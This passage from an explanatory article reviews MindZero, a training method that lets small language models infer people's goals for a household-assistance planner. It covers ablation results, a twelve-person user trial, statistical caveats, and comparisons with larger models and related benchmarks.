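| MindZero, from Llama-3.1-8B | 17.4% | 608 |
| MindZero, from Qwen3-4B | 19.1% | 201 |

On a chore that takes 60 steps alone, a 19.1 percent speedup saves almost 10 steps, and a 2.3 percent speedup saves just over 1. MindZero's lead over Gemini-3-Flash is about half a step, so the two were practically equal. The gain from training is much larger and appeared with both Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B.

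MindZero also did better than Qwen3-235B, the model that scored its answers in training, so it must have learned something other than how to copy the larger model's guesses. Judging whether a proposed goal fits the evidence is probably easier than coming up with the goal.

Training failed with a third model, Llama-3.2-3B, which reached 4.3 percent, up from 2.3. It couldn't write its proposed goals in the required format, so Zhang and colleagues first trained it on answers from the untrained Llama-3.1-8B. It learned the format, but apparently also picked up the poor quality of those answers. A version of the same model trained to answer two-choice questions about people's goals and beliefs got 77.8 percent right, the best of the three MindZero models. Accuracy on such questions is therefore not a reliable sign of how much a model can help.

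The large models had to answer without extended reasoning, because a helper needs a new guess at every step. On the two-choice questions, reasoning raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 65.0 to 73.5 percent. Its 9.4 percent speedup without reasoning may therefore understate how well it could help with more time.

### What happens without the entropy term

Zhang and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time, always starting from Qwen3-4B:

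| Version | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Full MindZero | 19.1% |
| No prior | 17.0% |
| One candidate goal | 10.3% |
| No entropy term | 5.2% |

In their conference slides, the researchers attribute the diversity of the model's guesses to the prior, the use of several candidates and the entropy term together. Of the three, the prior made the least difference to speedup, perhaps because the instructions already name the chores and the permitted destinations, which rules out many silly goals.

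Surprisingly, the model in the last row, trained without the entropy term, helped less than a model that could name only one goal, even though it still writes out a list. Zhang and colleagues explain that without the term, the model becomes overconfident in a single prediction too early. This accounts for the loss compared with the full version, because the planner is cautious only when the probabilities it receives show uncertainty. Under NOPA's published settings, a near placement needed a probability of 0.82 to be worth starting. If the model gives a probability of 1 when the true value is 0.75, the helper starts a placement it would otherwise have left alone, and it is wrong a quarter of the time.

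But a model with one candidate is just as certain, because its single goal has a weight of 1. The entropy is therefore zero, and the reward is the log of that goal's score. Without the entropy term, a model with ten candidates can get at most the same reward, by putting all its weight on the highest-scoring goal. In theory, the two models should learn to make the same guess.

The low-weight goals may explain the difference. If nine of the ten goals have almost no weight, the reward hardly depends on what they are, so training does little to make them sensible. But they can still affect the planner. NOPA estimates how soon the person will do a subtask by taking the smallest number across all candidate goals, regardless of their probability. If MindZero's planner does the same, an implausible goal with a weight of 0.01 can make the helper drop a useful delivery. A model that proposes only one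 goal has no low-weight goals to cause this.

The gap between 10.3 and 5.2 could also be luck. In the trial with people, MindZero's speedup typically varied by about 13 percentage points between chores. With that much variation and 16 independent episodes per version, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 4.5 points. The gap is only slightly larger than that error, while the drop from 19.1 to 5.2 is about three times the error. The results are therefore fairly good evidence that the entropy term matters, but weak evidence that false confidence is worse than a single guess.

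### Guesses that keep changing

Zhang and colleagues also tested the method in a ten-by-ten grid with eight coloured objects. The person wants to put two particular objects next to each other, so there are 28 possible goals. The person walks to the nearer object and carries it to the other one, pausing after each move while carrying it. They take a random action 15 percent of the time. The helper can bring the second object towards the person.

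GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash were the two large models whose changing guesses gave no speedup here, because the helper kept turning around.

A helper that keeps changing its guess about a person's goal can waste many steps. Suppose it is midway between two objects, five steps from each. If it keeps the same guess, even a wrong one, it reaches an object in five steps. If it picks one of the two objects at random at every step, it needs 25 steps on average to reach either, and if it alternates between them at every step, it never reaches either.

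This helper hedged by keeping two candidate goals and weighting the value of each move by their probabilities. But when both the goals and the weights change at every step, the move with the best average value changes too. Even a planner that handles uncertainty well can't correct for beliefs that change for no reason.

A belief that follows Bayes' rule changes only as much as the latest action justifies. MindZero's reward scores each guess against everything the person has done so far, so one more action usually changes the best guess only slightly, even though the reward has no explicit term for stability. A large model that makes a fresh guess at each step has not been trained this way.

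Gemini-3-Flash correctly answered 68 percent of two-choice questions about this grid world, so its answers carried some information about the person's goal. GPT-5.2 scored 50.7 percent, about chance, so its guesses would probably have been useless even if they had been steady.

MindZero achieved speedups of 23.0 and 24.5 percent in the grid world with two models that can read images. The comparison with the other models is not quite fair, because only MindZero's instructions said that the person always goes to the nearer object first and required it to list the objects in that order. Some of the difference may therefore be due to the instructions rather than the training.

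The large models did much better in the household task. The helper may have acted more consistently there because the particle filter retains earlier guesses and many household goals share placements. For example, if the helper's guess changes from two table settings to three, it still fetches the same first plate.

### The trial with twelve people

Twelve students at Johns Hopkins University then played the person in four of the household test chores, in sessions of about an hour. These are the average numbers of steps they took:

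| Chore | Alone | Untrained Qwen3-4B | MindZero | Gemini-3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70 | 56 | 51 | 50 |
| Second | 47 | 58 | 44 | 39 |
| Third | 47 | 43 | 41 | 44 |
| Fourth | 114 | 119 | 97 | 91 |
| Total | 278 | 276 | 233 | 224 |
| Average speedup | | 2.6% | 19.7% | 23.4% |

The untrained model slowed people down on the second and fourth chores. MindZero sped up all four, although it saved only 3 of 47 steps on the second.

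The trial gives stronger evidence for the benefit of training than for the ranking of MindZero and Gemini. MindZero's speedup was higher than the untrained model's on every chore, by an average of 17 percentage points. A paired test on the four chores gives a p-value of about 0.03 and a 95 percent confidence interval of 3 to 31 points. Training therefore very likely helped, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

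Gemini-3-Flash did better than MindZero on three of the chores and worse on one. Zhang and colleagues report a p-value of 0.24 for the difference, which matches a one-sided test on the four averages. A one-sided test looks for a difference in only one direction. The usual two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.49.

The paper's standard errors, 6.3 points for MindZero and 6.4 for Gemini, also reflect how much the results varied between chores, not between the twelve people. This matters if some of them are much easier to help than others.

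### How far the results reach

The 16 test episodes cover four types of chore, with four episodes each. They don't include getting snacks, the fifth type in the original benchmark.

The paper's main text describes the training and test apartments as different, but its appendix lists apartment 3 in both sets. This may be a misprint, since apartment 4 appears in neither. If it isn't, some test episodes took place in a home where the model had trained, and the results are weaker evidence of how MindZero would do in an unfamiliar one.

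The instructions also narrow the goals a model has to consider. They name the chores, state that there is only one destination, and restrict the answer to eleven kinds of object and five places. All the language models got this information, so it doesn't favour MindZero over the others. But it makes the task easier than it would be in a home where the person might be doing a chore that isn't listed, such as packing a picnic.

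For the same reason, MindZero's percentages can't be compared with NOPA's ratios. The formula is the same, and the 2023 helper that knew the goal scored 1.29, or 129 percent in these units, but this doesn't mean that MindZero provides about a seventh of the possible help. Puig and colleagues used different episodes and didn't tell the helper the types of chore. The 2026 tests included neither NOPA nor a helper that knew the goal, so the highest possible speedup in those 16 episodes is unknown.

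Results can differ a lot even between tests that use the same planner. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) used that planner on 20 other episodes. A random goal gave a speedup of 6.3 percent there, instead of −2.2 percent, although it slowed the person down in half of the episodes. The paper's method uses a large language model to propose goals and estimate how likely each action would be, then applies Bayes' rule explicitly. It achieved a speedup of 27.7 percent, compared with 6.8 percent when the same language model, GPT-4o, was used to guess the goal directly.

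The 2026 study left AutoToM out of its tests of assistance because it is too slow. A helper needs an answer at every step, and AutoToM averaged about 27 calls to a language model per question in its own tests. The study did compare AutoToM with MindZero on the two-choice household questions. With Qwen3-4B, AutoToM got 54.7 percent right, while MindZero got 72.7 percent and used less than a tenth of the computation. With Gemini-3-Flash, AutoToM got 80.2 percent, better than any version of MindZero. Explicit inference with a strong model may therefore still give better guesses than a small trained model when there is time for it.

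GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash date from late 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced them, so an untrained model may now achieve larger speedups than they did. Recent tests of language models on related tasks don't measure goal guessing on its own. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) had newer models carry out household chores themselves. On chores that required placing two objects, Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in four of five, GPT-6 Astra in two and Claude Fable in one. A model can fail such a chore because it handles the objects badly, whereas in Online Watch-And-Help the planner handles the objects and the model only has to guess the goal.

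*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) is closer to goal inference. It gives a language model a person's plan and part of their goal, and the model must infer the rest. An answer is correct only if it names every hidden part of the goal and nothing else. Guessing two plates when the person wants three therefore counts as a complete failure, even though a helper that brought two would have saved the person most of the work.
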